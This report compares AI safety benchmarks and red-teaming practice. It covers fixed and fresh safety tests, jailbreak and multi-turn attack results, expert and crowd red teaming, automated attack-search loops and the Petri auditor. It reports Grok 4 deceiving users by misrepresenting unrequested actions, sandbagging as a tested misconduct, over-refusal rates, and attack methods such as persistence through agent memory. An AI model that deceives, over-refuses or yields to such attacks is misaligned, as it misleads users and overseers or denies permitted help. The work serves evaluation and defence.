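| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6% | 21 | 99.1% | 3 |

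The overall τ between the two safety rankings was −0.016 (95% confidence interval −0.394 to 0.360). Calculating τ from the published ranks gives the same figure for 20 models, without the four from Google's Gemma-3 family. For all 24 models, it gives about −0.10, which is still close to no agreement.

### Two properties in one average

The fixed safety score is an average of nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two use a content filter to look for harmful language in its answers. When Deniz and colleagues removed the two filter tests, τ rose from −0.016 to 0.670, with an interval from 0.478 to 0.841. The old refusal tests therefore ranked the models much as the new refusal prompts did, and the disagreement came mainly from averaging two properties into one score.

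Two of the nine tests could have this much influence because the overall scores were so close together. Outside Alibaba's five Qwen 3.5 models, 18 of the 19 models scored between 92% and just over 99% overall. The Qwen models scored only about 42% on one of the filter tests, which takes about six points off their average if all nine tests count equally. They took the bottom five places on the fixed leaderboard, although they handled more than 98% of the fresh prompts safely. The near-zero result depends heavily on this one family. Without it, the published ranks of the remaining 15 models give a τ of about 0.47, even with the filter tests included.

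It is not clear why these models did badly on the filter tests. Deniz and colleagues suggest that models which refuse often produce little text for the filter to score, but a refusal should also contain nothing to flag. The filter may instead have reacted to the reasoning that Qwen models write out before they answer. In the study's privacy test, this reasoning often repeated private details that the final answer withheld.

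The researchers looked for the same problem in HELM Safety, an independent leaderboard that covers ten of the models. Its overall score had a τ of 0.600 with the fresh prompts, and an average of its refusal tests had 0.511, so narrowing the score did not improve agreement there. One HELM test, which measures over-refusal, had a τ of −0.511, meaning it ranked about three-quarters of model pairs in the opposite order from the fresh prompts. This supports the warning against mixing properties, but ten models is a small sample, and two of them appear to be different versions from those SSP-Bench tested.

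The fresh safety prompts have a related weakness, because a model can do well on them by refusing almost anything sensitive. Claude 3.5 Haiku came second on safety but answered only 67.8% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, while Gemini 3 Flash came second to last on safety and answered all of them. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A buyer who wants both safety and helpfulness therefore needs both the safety score and the share of harmless questions answered.

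Fixed tests can rank models in the right order but still make the gap between them look too small to matter. The Gemma-3 family has four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On the fixed tests, the smallest model scored 93.3% and the largest 92.2%, a gap of 1.1 points. On the fresh prompts, the gap was 8.3 points, with the smallest at 93.8% and the largest at 85.5%. The largest model often gave a warning and then provided the harmful help anyway.

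The size of the Gemma-3 gap is uncertain. In a separate table in the study comparing two judges, the largest model's safe rate is only 13.5% under the judge used for the main results. The percentages for each type of harm also suggest that the Gemma-3 models received a different set of prompts from the other models. It may therefore be fair to compare Gemma-3 models with each other but not with their rivals.

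### When every model passes one test and fails the other

FAR.AI's researchers found much larger differences between direct requests and attacks. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, they report that a reusable attack raised the model's harmful compliance from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%. The attack worked in every area they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber threats.

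Struppek and colleagues had found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another leading Chinese open-weight model, in May 2026. It refused every direct request, but three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. The attacks took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest needed only an ordinary user's access, while the other two needed more control over the model's input. Under attack, the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers could still be useful to someone planning harm.

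These results don't show that the two tests rank models differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both look nearly perfect on direct requests and both fail almost completely under attack, so either figure would do little to help a buyer choose between them. The time or money needed to break each model is more useful for ranking. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that this cost varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

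MLCommons, an industry association that develops benchmarks, tested a larger group of 39 open-weight systems (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*). It gave them 1,200 ordinary harmful prompts and then versions of the same prompts rewritten with known jailbreak methods. The average share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. No system did better under attack, and 35 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale.

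Of those 35, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two. If every system had dropped by the same amount, the ranking would not have changed, so this pattern is compatible with substantial agreement between the two tests. But the grades are too broad to show whether systems within a grade changed places. Five systems fell from "Good" to "Poor", so the ordinary test had given them the same grade as systems that proved more resistant. MLCommons kept the systems anonymous, so although buyers can use the finding, they cannot use the ranking to choose a system.

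Judge error also makes the size of the average drop doubtful. On a check set of attack prompts, the judge missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. If those rates held in the main test, correcting for them would lower the failure rate under attack from 40% to about 19%. Measuring how much the attacks raised the failure rate would also require correcting the rate on ordinary prompts.

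### One message against a conversation

A red-teamer can respond to a refusal, whereas many safety benchmarks send one message and score one reply. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, tested 15 closed models from five companies both ways. Each model received 2,006 single messages, many of which already used manipulation. In the multi-turn tests, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, for example by rephrasing a refused request or escalating gradually.

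The two methods ranked the models differently. The table shows the eight models whose success rates differed by more than 15 points, along with Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-message rate.

| Model | Attack success, single message | Attack success, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
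| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off look equally weak when tested with single messages, but in conversation Nova 2 Lite has the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok has the highest. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut its rate in conversation by about 45 points. Buyers therefore need results for the exact settings they plan to use.

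The Nova models' lower attack success rates in conversation are odd, because an attacker with several messages can always start with one that works on its own. With the same goals and the same way of counting, a good multi-turn attacker should do at least as well as a single-turn one. The lower rates probably come from differences between the two tests. The tests used different sets of attacks, and the conversational rate is the share of individual attacks that succeeded (an average of about five per conversation), not the share of goals an attacker eventually reached.

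The conversational results are also less precise than 6,986 independent attacks would give, because the attacks came from 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, and attacks within a conversation are unlikely to be independent. This matters little for the 80-point gap between Nova 2 Lite and Grok with reasoning off, but it could change the order of several Claude and GPT models whose rates are within a few points of each other.

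Conversational strategy made less difference on average than the choice of model. The average success rates for five strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation, ranged from 20% to 30%, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

### Whether more capable models resist attacks better

Evidence from one competition suggests that a buyer can't use capability benchmarks as even a rough safety ranking. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes the competition, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with the security company Gray Swan. Competitors attacked models in a range of situations, and the researchers compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but differences in GPQA scores accounted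 for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Davies attributes most of the progress in resistance to deliberate investment, such as extra safety training and separate programs that flag harmful conversations. The institute's team broke one model in about 10 minutes with a known public attack. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Resistance can also vary within a model, depending on where the developer has invested. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Davies acknowledges that hours of work are a rough measure, because they depend on the attackers' skill and on which attacks they already know.

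The weak link with GPQA contrasts with an older concern that safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and training compute. According to Conley and Chang's summary, many popular safety benchmarks closely tracked both, including tests of truthfulness and of resistance to fixed attacks. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, hence the title. Resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had a much weaker link with capability.

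That difference is a reason to expect fixed and adaptive tests to rank models differently. If a fixed safety test largely measures capability, and resistance to a live attacker depends more on specific defences, a very capable model with weak defences could do well on the fixed test but badly against a live attacker. GPT-5.4 may be an example. Attackers in conversation succeeded against it about twice as often as against its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, where they succeeded about 12% and 13% of the time.

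The technology services company TELUS Digital reports that models with 10 billion parameters or fewer failed to resist attacks 86% of the time, and that large models failed far less often. Results on SSP-Bench do not fit this pattern. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model gave safe answers to 98.6% of the fresh prompts, and the smallest Gemma-3 model did better than the largest. Size may matter for some attacks or model families, but it is not a dependable substitute for testing a model's defences.

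### When the rankings agree

Rankings agree best when both tests measure the same property in a similar way, as the other parts of SSP-Bench also show. The table compares SSP-Bench's fresh prompts with fixed tests on the same 20 models. The privacy figure is calculated from the published ranks.

| Property and fixed tests | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Safety, all nine tests | −0.016 |
| Safety, seven refusal tests | 0.670 |
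| Answering harmless questions | 0.649 |
| Avoiding false statements | 0.567 |
| Protecting private information | about 0.41 |

Tests in the same category can still measure different things. Two fixed tests that ask for plain facts correlated with the fresh factual questions at τ = 0.695 and 0.653. TruthfulQA, a fixed test about common misconceptions, correlated at only 0.289, although the leaderboard lists all three in the same category.

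Among the properties that were not mixed together, the two tests' rankings agreed least on privacy, perhaps because the results depended so much on how the request was worded. GPT-5 mini never revealed the private details when the request looked like a database query, but it revealed them 93.4% of the time when asked to paraphrase a document. If the fresh test had used a different mix of these requests, its ranking could have changed.

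Adversarial tests may disagree with each other as well as with fixed tests. Goel and colleagues found that systems varied widely in which jailbreak methods affected them. All but one of the methods reduced at least one system's safe answers by more than 30 points, and all but one made at least one system safer. Two red teams that favour different methods could therefore rank the same models differently, even if both work carefully.

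A τ of 0.670 also means that the old refusal tests and the fresh prompts ranked about one pair of models in six in opposite orders. Two batches of fresh prompts disagreed on only about one pair in thirty, so the random choice of prompts probably doesn't explain most of those reversals. A fixed refusal test can help a buyer rule out models that comply with plain harmful requests, but it is a poor way to choose between two finalists with similar scores.

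## How people carry out red teaming and what their campaigns find

Before a red-team campaign starts, its organisers have to decide who attacks, which version of the model the attackers get, how long they have and what counts as a failure. Two publications explain how. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's work with outside experts, which goes back to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in 2026. The manual covers models, the applications around them and AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks.

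### From threat model to report

OpenAI begins a campaign by deciding what to look for. Ahmad and colleagues advise organisers to give each area of testing a hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas, since they have seen early test results and know where the new model is likely to be more capable. Outside testers can add to the list. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, misinformation and bias were higher priorities.

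These priorities determine who should do the testing. Before OpenAI released its o1 models, scientists tested how well the models wrote protocols for biological experiments and handled laboratory safety. Other campaigns may need people who know medicine, the law or the politics of a region. An internal team can start earlier and test things the company can't show outsiders for legal or commercial reasons. Outsiders have less reason to go easy on the product, but some have research or business interests of their own, and early access to a model can give them a head start on competitors.

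Organisers must also choose which version of the model the testers get. Ahmad and colleagues compare four options.

| What testers get | What they can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Risks in the underlying model, including new ones | How the finished product behaves, and abilities that later training adds |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether its refusals hold | How well the finished system protects against misuse |
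| Unreleased model with safeguards in both the model and the system | Whether refusals and filters hold together | Monitoring and enforcement that begin after release |
| Released product | How all the defences work together | Nothing about the defences, but users already have access |

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs tests with all safeguards switched on, because a weakness found in an early version may no longer exist. A buyer should look for tests of the released product and check their dates, since developers keep changing models after release.

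Organisers can give testers loose or strict instructions. OpenAI often lets testers explore as they like when it wants to discover unknown risks, but it may specify the threat model and reporting format when it wants to examine a known risk. Feffer and Sinha point out that detailed instructions can steer testers towards problems the organisers already had in mind, while vague ones can produce findings with little relevance to real use. The interface also affects what testers can do. Testers who use the ordinary product see what users see, those with programming access can run many prompts by script, and a specialised platform can show several answers to one prompt side by side.

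Testers write up each finding as they go. OpenAI usually asks for the full prompt and answer, the category of harm, and a risk rating with the reasons for it. Its staff then check whether a company policy covers the example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change the behaviour they want from the model. They faced this decision when testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice in spoken conversations. OpenAI decided the model should keep to its preset voices, then built safeguards and a new test to detect departures from them. With DALL-E, testers got past the filters on sexual images by asking for innocent things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release.

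OWASP's manual divides a campaign into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes the work in each phase as set out in a July draft. During reconnaissance, for example, testers may work out which family of models a product uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests. They then map every point where someone could reach or influence the system, and use the map to plan their attacks.

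The persistence phase has no counterpart in OpenAI's 2024 paper. Once an attack has worked, testers check whether it can outlast the conversation by corrupting an agent's memory or tools, and whether it can make the system take actions that should be off limits. They then measure what data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread. This phase matters a great deal to a company that gives an assistant access to its files, because a jailbreak that stays in the assistant's memory and affects the next user is a much bigger problem than one that ends with the chat.

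In the last phase of OWASP's method, the team pairs each working attack with a way to detect it and adds the attack to the tests that run whenever the software changes. OpenAI also turns findings into repeatable tests, partly because a human campaign is too expensive to repeat for every update.

Publishing the results creates a risk, because attackers can use a new jailbreak until the developer fixes it. OpenAI therefore controls who sees the details. A developer can still publish which versions the testers attacked and when, what they looked for, and the testers' backgrounds. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), people who find a jailbreak outside an organised campaign have no safe and reliable way to tell the company, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

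### Why graders score the request apart from the response

Severity is hard to judge when the same answer can help both a defender and an attacker. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments, handles this problem in cybersecurity. A port scanner, for instance, finds the open entry points on a network, which a security team can then close or a criminal can use to get in. Most people who ask a model for this sort of help are developers, students or defenders.

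Scale's graders therefore give every conversation two scores. They first rate the request from the prompt alone, so that the answer doesn't affect how innocent or malicious the request looks. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who receives an explanation of an attack must still write the code and find a target, while one who receives working code only has to find a target.

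The two scores give a severity of P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). Supplying a working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a victim. When a request names a victim, even describing a method can count as a failure. Graders ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional tester. They also judge the conversation as a whole, so an attacker gains nothing by asking for a tool in three harmless-looking pieces.

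Keeping the scores separate also reveals over-refusal. Scale writes four versions of one topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that refuses all four has failed on the harmless ones, but it would get a perfect score on attack success rate alone.

In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 human-written cyber-misuse prompts on six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and two stayed under 1%.

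This was a static test with one message per prompt, so it measures how models handle a red team's stored attacks but not what the same people could achieve by responding to a refusal. It also used a simpler rule than the two-score method: a language model judged each answer and counted it as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a hundred, that would be enough to produce all the violations of the two best models, so a buyer can't reliably rank those two from these results. Errors that small could not explain the gap between 44% and 16%.

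Oathout and colleagues argue that a frontier model that refuses to explain a port scanner protects nobody, because an attacker will use a more permissive model. This argument is persuasive for knowledge that any open-weight model can supply but weaker for difficult attacks that only the most capable models can help with, so a developer has to decide which kind of request it is refusing. Scale now recommends testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having cybersecurity experts judge whether the result is dangerous.

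### Expert teams and the hours it takes to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute's team measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to break them. Davies reported that this took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another that came out six months later. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes what appears to be the same pair as a 40-fold increase in expert effort. It counts the safeguards as broken when the expert finds a universal jailbreak that gets the model to comply with a high proportion of the harmful requests its developer trained it to refuse. Both attacks concerned biological misuse and worked about equally well.

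That increase partly reflects the difference between using an old attack and finding a new one, because the 10 minutes leave out the time somebody else had spent inventing the public attack that the team used on the first model. The increase still matters to a developer, because real attackers can look up old attacks too, and a model that blocks those attacks has removed the easiest way in.

The time needed to get past safeguards also varies between companies and kinds of harm. The latest models from different providers took the institute's team from about 30 minutes to five hours, according to Davies. One model lasted five hours on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on non-biological requests. A buyer who runs a public chatbot may care most about the non-biological requests and have little use for the five-hour result. Davies saw much less progress on models whose weights attackers can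 alter, because attackers can remove the safeguards directly.

More recent results concern cybersecurity. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026 the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified for the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

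GPT-5.5's six hours and the earlier model's seven don't show that safeguards have weakened, because one figure is for cyber misuse and the other is for biological misuse, which developers defend more heavily. Davies also says that the institute's team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve, so defences could be getting better even if the time to break them stays constant. A short time doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, because it is measured without checking whether the harmful answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

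Greater access from the developer can also help testers find weaknesses faster. When the institute tested safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed and internal policy guidance. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and they could have individual defences switched off to study the rest. A criminal without such help would probably need longer, but many criminals can work at once, and they don't have to stop after a few days.

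FAR.AI's leaderboard measures security in dollars. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems to conflict with the British results for GPT-5.6, but the institute tested before launch, and OpenAI blocked the attacks the institute reported. FAR.AI may also have had less access or used different methods. A buyer can reasonably prefer these two models to the others on the leaderboard, but the British results are a reason to treat $14,000 as the limit of one team's search and to expect others to find cheaper attacks.

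### What thousands of competitors find

Public competitions use a crowd instead of a few experts. Gray Swan's Arena has run 19 challenges since September 2024, according to the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Competitors have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models, and the company has paid out more than $1 million in prizes. The models are anonymous, which should make it harder for competitors to single out a particular developer.

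The newest challenge, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and ranked 24 models by the share of attempts that broke them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

The tracker also lists unlabelled totals of 4,508 red-teamers, 5.7 million attempts, 157,308 breaks and 26 models. These can't describe the whole Arena, which has tested 147 models, and they aren't a reliable measure of the November round's size because that ranking has 24 models. Whichever competition they come from, they show that skill is unevenly spread. Only 1,179 of the competitors (26%) broke anything, and they averaged about 133 breaks each. A small campaign could easily recruit none of these successful competitors and report no breaks.

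An "attempt" in those totals is a single message from a user, so the rates look lower than many readers would expect. A competitor who uses nine messages to set up an attack and succeeds on the tenth has a 10% break rate, even though they broke the model in their only conversation. If the November rates use the same definition, and if every message had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 231 messages for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and six for Nemotron. These are only rough estimates because real messages build on each other, but they show that a 0.3% rate still gives an attacker a realistic chance of success in an afternoon.

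A competition is clearly better than separate expert campaigns for ranking models, because one crowd attacks all of them under the same rules. It is less useful for estimating how well a determined specialist would do, because competitors focus on attacks that can win, and a prize for the number of breaks would reward easy ones. Gray Swan uses attacks from the Arena in its own benchmarks and publishes results for each model, so buyers can compare models using some of what the crowd discovers.

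### Testing by a wider public

The best-known attempt to involve the public took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in the United States, where attendees attacked models from several companies. Feffer and Sinha examined it as one of six cases. They found that crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and that people at live events could complete only one. With so little time, crowds tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce, so more complicated risks may have gone untested no matter how many people took part.

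For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observed three public events and interviewed 26 people. They found such events useful as public education, since participants learn how the models fail. But the public takes part only after a company has built the system, and has no say in whether or how to build it. The researchers also want red teams to examine the organisation behind a model and the society in which people use it. Red teams in military and security work often find that an organisation's routines could lead to an accident. Someone who can only type prompts into a chatbot is unlikely to find that kind of problem.

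Microsoft is trying a slower way to widen participation. In July 2026, it announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. It has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is assembling a network of specialists who can join its red team when a test requires a language, culture or technical field that its own staff don't know well. The company argues that no single internal team can supply all of this knowledge.

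The gifts come without conditions, which protects the laboratories' independence but means that Microsoft can't count on them to test any particular product. The sums seem modest. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support* (Pistorius, 2026) puts the University of Washington's share at $25,000. If the other gifts are about the same size, the total is about $450,000. The announcement describes funding and plans but gives no test results, so it is too early to say whether regional specialists find failures that Microsoft's own team would have missed.

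### Whose idea of harm, and who bears the cost

Testers in different places may also disagree about what counts as a failure, so two competent red teams could report different failure rates for the same answers. Feffer and Sinha sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk studied. They found 69 that covered only risks on which people disagree, such as hate speech, and 19 that covered only harms they think almost anyone would recognise, such as leaking private information. Another 14 covered both and two covered neither. One benchmark in the survey measures agreement with Chinese values, while many others reflect those of the English-speaking world.

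The classification is open to dispute. Feffer and Sinha count bomb-making instructions among the risks on which people disagree, partly because similar information is available elsewhere, but many developers would object. Whoever is right, their advice is sound that organisers should define a harmful answer, and justify the definition, before testing starts. In OpenAI's campaigns, testers can disagree with the company about what is acceptable, but the company decides what to do about each finding. A buyer whose users have different norms should ask for a sample of the answers and grade them again by those norms.

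Judging answers is becoming harder as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues expect that testers will need more specialised knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer and more effort to provoke one. An amateur who can recognise an abusive reply may not be able to tell whether a laboratory protocol would work. These demands make an already expensive method more expensive, and OpenAI warns that smaller organisations may not be able to afford campaigns like its own on a large scale.

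Few developers say what they spend on red teaming. None of the six cases that Feffer and Sinha studied included a complete cost. Developers usually disclosed what they paid crowd workers but not what expert teams cost, even though two of the campaigns lasted six or seven months. Without that information, outsiders can't plan a comparable test. Readers also can't tell how much effort went into a campaign that reported no problems, which matters because a campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains.

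Testers have to think like attackers and read harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can harm them psychologically, especially if they come from marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Feffer and Sinha want developers to involve marginalised people directly, because they may suffer most from failures that nobody anticipated. Together, these papers suggest that the people best able to recognise some harms may also find them the most distressing to test for, so organisers should budget for support from the start.

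### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and Sinha argue that red teaming can become security theatre, largely because of what happened after the six campaigns. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold its model. Only half published examples of the behaviour. Developers often left out the details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes worked. An internal team may be reluctant to recommend blocking its employer's product, and an external team usually has no power to enforce such a recommendation.

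The paper's own evidence weakens its objection that red teaming may be theatre. In every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which an exercise done only for show wouldn't do. Releasing a model after a campaign doesn't prove the campaign was theatre either, because the developer may have fixed the worst problems first, as OpenAI did with DALL-E's filters.

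Feffer and Sinha propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a campaign. These cover the model version, the threat model, the testers and their resources, the level of risk the organisers will accept, and who is responsible for fixing what the testers find. Published guidance now addresses many of these questions. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), which revises a September 2024 version, gives official instructions for testing before and after release. OWASP released its first guide for generative AI in January 2025, according to Sauter's *OWASP Red Teaming*. Ahmad and colleagues, who thank Feffer for feedback on their paper, agree that red teaming alone cannot solve every problem.

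Written procedures make red teaming less vague, but they do less to ensure that its findings have consequences. The UK AI Security Institute's timed tests are hard to dismiss as theatre, because the institute doesn't sell the models and it states what its experts must achieve within the time limit. But the institute doesn't decide whether OpenAI releases a model, and it couldn't confirm that the final fix for GPT-5.5 worked. Ahmad and colleagues themselves say that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers. A developer can meet part of that demand by stating, before testing begins, which findings would delay the release.

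## How automated red teaming works and how it compares with people

Human red teaming campaigns are too expensive to repeat for every update, but a developer can run the same automated search on each version of a model, and a buyer can run it on each competing model. The value of the search depends on which attacks the software can generate and whether its judge correctly identifies the ones that succeed.

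### The search loop

An automated search starts from a list of seed goals, such as getting a model to leak private data. An attacker program turns a goal into a prompt and sends it to the target, the model under test. A judge, usually another model, scores the reply. The program keeps the prompts whose replies scored well, revises them and sends the revised versions. It stops when it reaches a preset limit, or earlier if further rounds find nothing new.

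*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The seeds come from research papers and databases of known vulnerabilities, and they cover six kinds of misconduct, including data leaks, misuse of tools and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A language model writes the first prompts for each kind. The program then swaps words, rearranges sentences, changes the surrounding story or strengthens the attack. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 for each kind of misconduct, using keyword rules, signs in the target's behaviour and a comparison of meanings.

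Not every program uses the whole loop. The main difference between methods is how they choose the next attack.

| Method | How it chooses the next attack | Does it learn from the target's replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack collection | Takes the next item on a stored list | No |
| Random recombination | Draws a new mixture of known techniques | No |
| Evolutionary search | Alters the prompts that have scored best so far | Yes |
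| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Samples from a model that earned rewards for successful attacks | Yes, while it trains |

Fixed collections of attacks make models easy to compare. Gray Swan keeps the attacks from its competitions private and runs them on new models. In November 2026, it estimated that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that adds a test of common adversarial techniques to four public evaluations. The index also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

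Random recombination can produce attacks that aren't on any list, but it wastes many attempts on combinations that are unlikely to work. An evolutionary search wastes fewer because it builds new attacks from those that have succeeded. Reinforcement learning uses the judge's score as a reward to train the attacker model to write more prompts like those that scored highly. The training takes many attempts, but the finished attacker can write new prompts with little computation, and some developers use such attackers while training their own models.

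A program that uses a language model can still produce only static tests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of four models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count an attack as static if a model rewrites the request once without seeing any of the target's replies. Adaptive attacks can still work on well-defended models after static ones stop making progress, but they cost far more to run.

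### Why a search repeats one trick

Suppose an automated red-teaming program is rewarded only for successful attacks. If one role-play works nine times in ten, and an approach the program has barely tried works one time in ten, it will keep using the role-play. After 100 attempts it may report about 90 successes, all due to one weakness. A developer who fixes that weakness will stop all 90 attacks but will have learned almost nothing about the model's other weaknesses.

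Wei and colleagues' program tries to maximise the sum of the judge's scores for every prompt and every kind of misconduct. Because the program could raise this total by adding versions of the same trick, they set three conditions. The number of prompts can't exceed the budget, the prompts must differ enough in meaning, wording or logic, and coverage must stay above a minimum. Coverage is the share of the six kinds of misconduct for which at least one prompt has passed the judge's threshold. If prompts have passed for four of the six, coverage is 0.67, and another success in one of those four doesn't raise it.

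With the same number of queries, this search found 47 confirmed failures, compared with 23 for an earlier automated attacker called AdvPrompter and 18 for attacks written from templates. By removing parts of their system, Wei and colleagues found that the variety condition kept the search from collapsing into templates and the coverage condition kept it from missing whole kinds of misconduct. They tested only one model, so the size of the advantage may differ on others.

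A reinforcement-learning attacker can get a similar push from a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones. If the bonus is too small, the attacker goes back to repeating one kind of attack, and if it is too large, the attacker writes novel prompts that don't work.

### Choosing a tool

Few organisations need to write this software themselves. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming tools. Eighteen could test a model directly, and the other five only helped testers, for example by generating prompts. Some tools are ready-made, such as Nvidia's Garak, which sends a model a large stored set of prompts and calculates an attack success rate. Others are frameworks, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, for which testers supply their own prompts and code. Microsoft's PyRIT can use one model to attack another.

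Each tool has a built-in threat model, which may not be the one the user needs. CSET gives the example of a tool that tries to trick an office assistant into emailing confidential information to an outsider. A good result on that test is little evidence that the assistant won't destroy the company's files on its own. Teams without programmers have fewer tools to choose from, because they need a ready-made interface.

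More than half of the tools used an AI judge, and none provided a built-in way for people to score answers. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the scores were. Since a judge's errors can reverse the ranking of two models, a buyer should prefer a tool that saves every prompt and reply, so someone can check a sample by hand.

### Petri and other automated auditors

A jailbreak search tests whether a model will help someone who wants to do harm. But a model may also deceive an honest user, flatter them, or take drastic action nobody asked for. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that tests for these behaviors as well as for cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic said it automated this work because models can now misbehave in far more ways than researchers could test by hand.

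A Petri test begins with a seed instruction, which describes a situation and what to look for in it. An auditor model acts out the situation with the target model over many turns, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the target uses. A judge model then reads the conversation and scores it on qualities such as deception. The auditor can adapt to the target's behavior, but every target gets the same seeds, so the results are easier to compare than those of an open-ended campaign.

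Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds on each model with each of two auditors. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored all 362 conversations per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it when questioned. Anthropic makes Claude, but using judges from three companies makes simple favouritism a less likely explanation for Claude's result.

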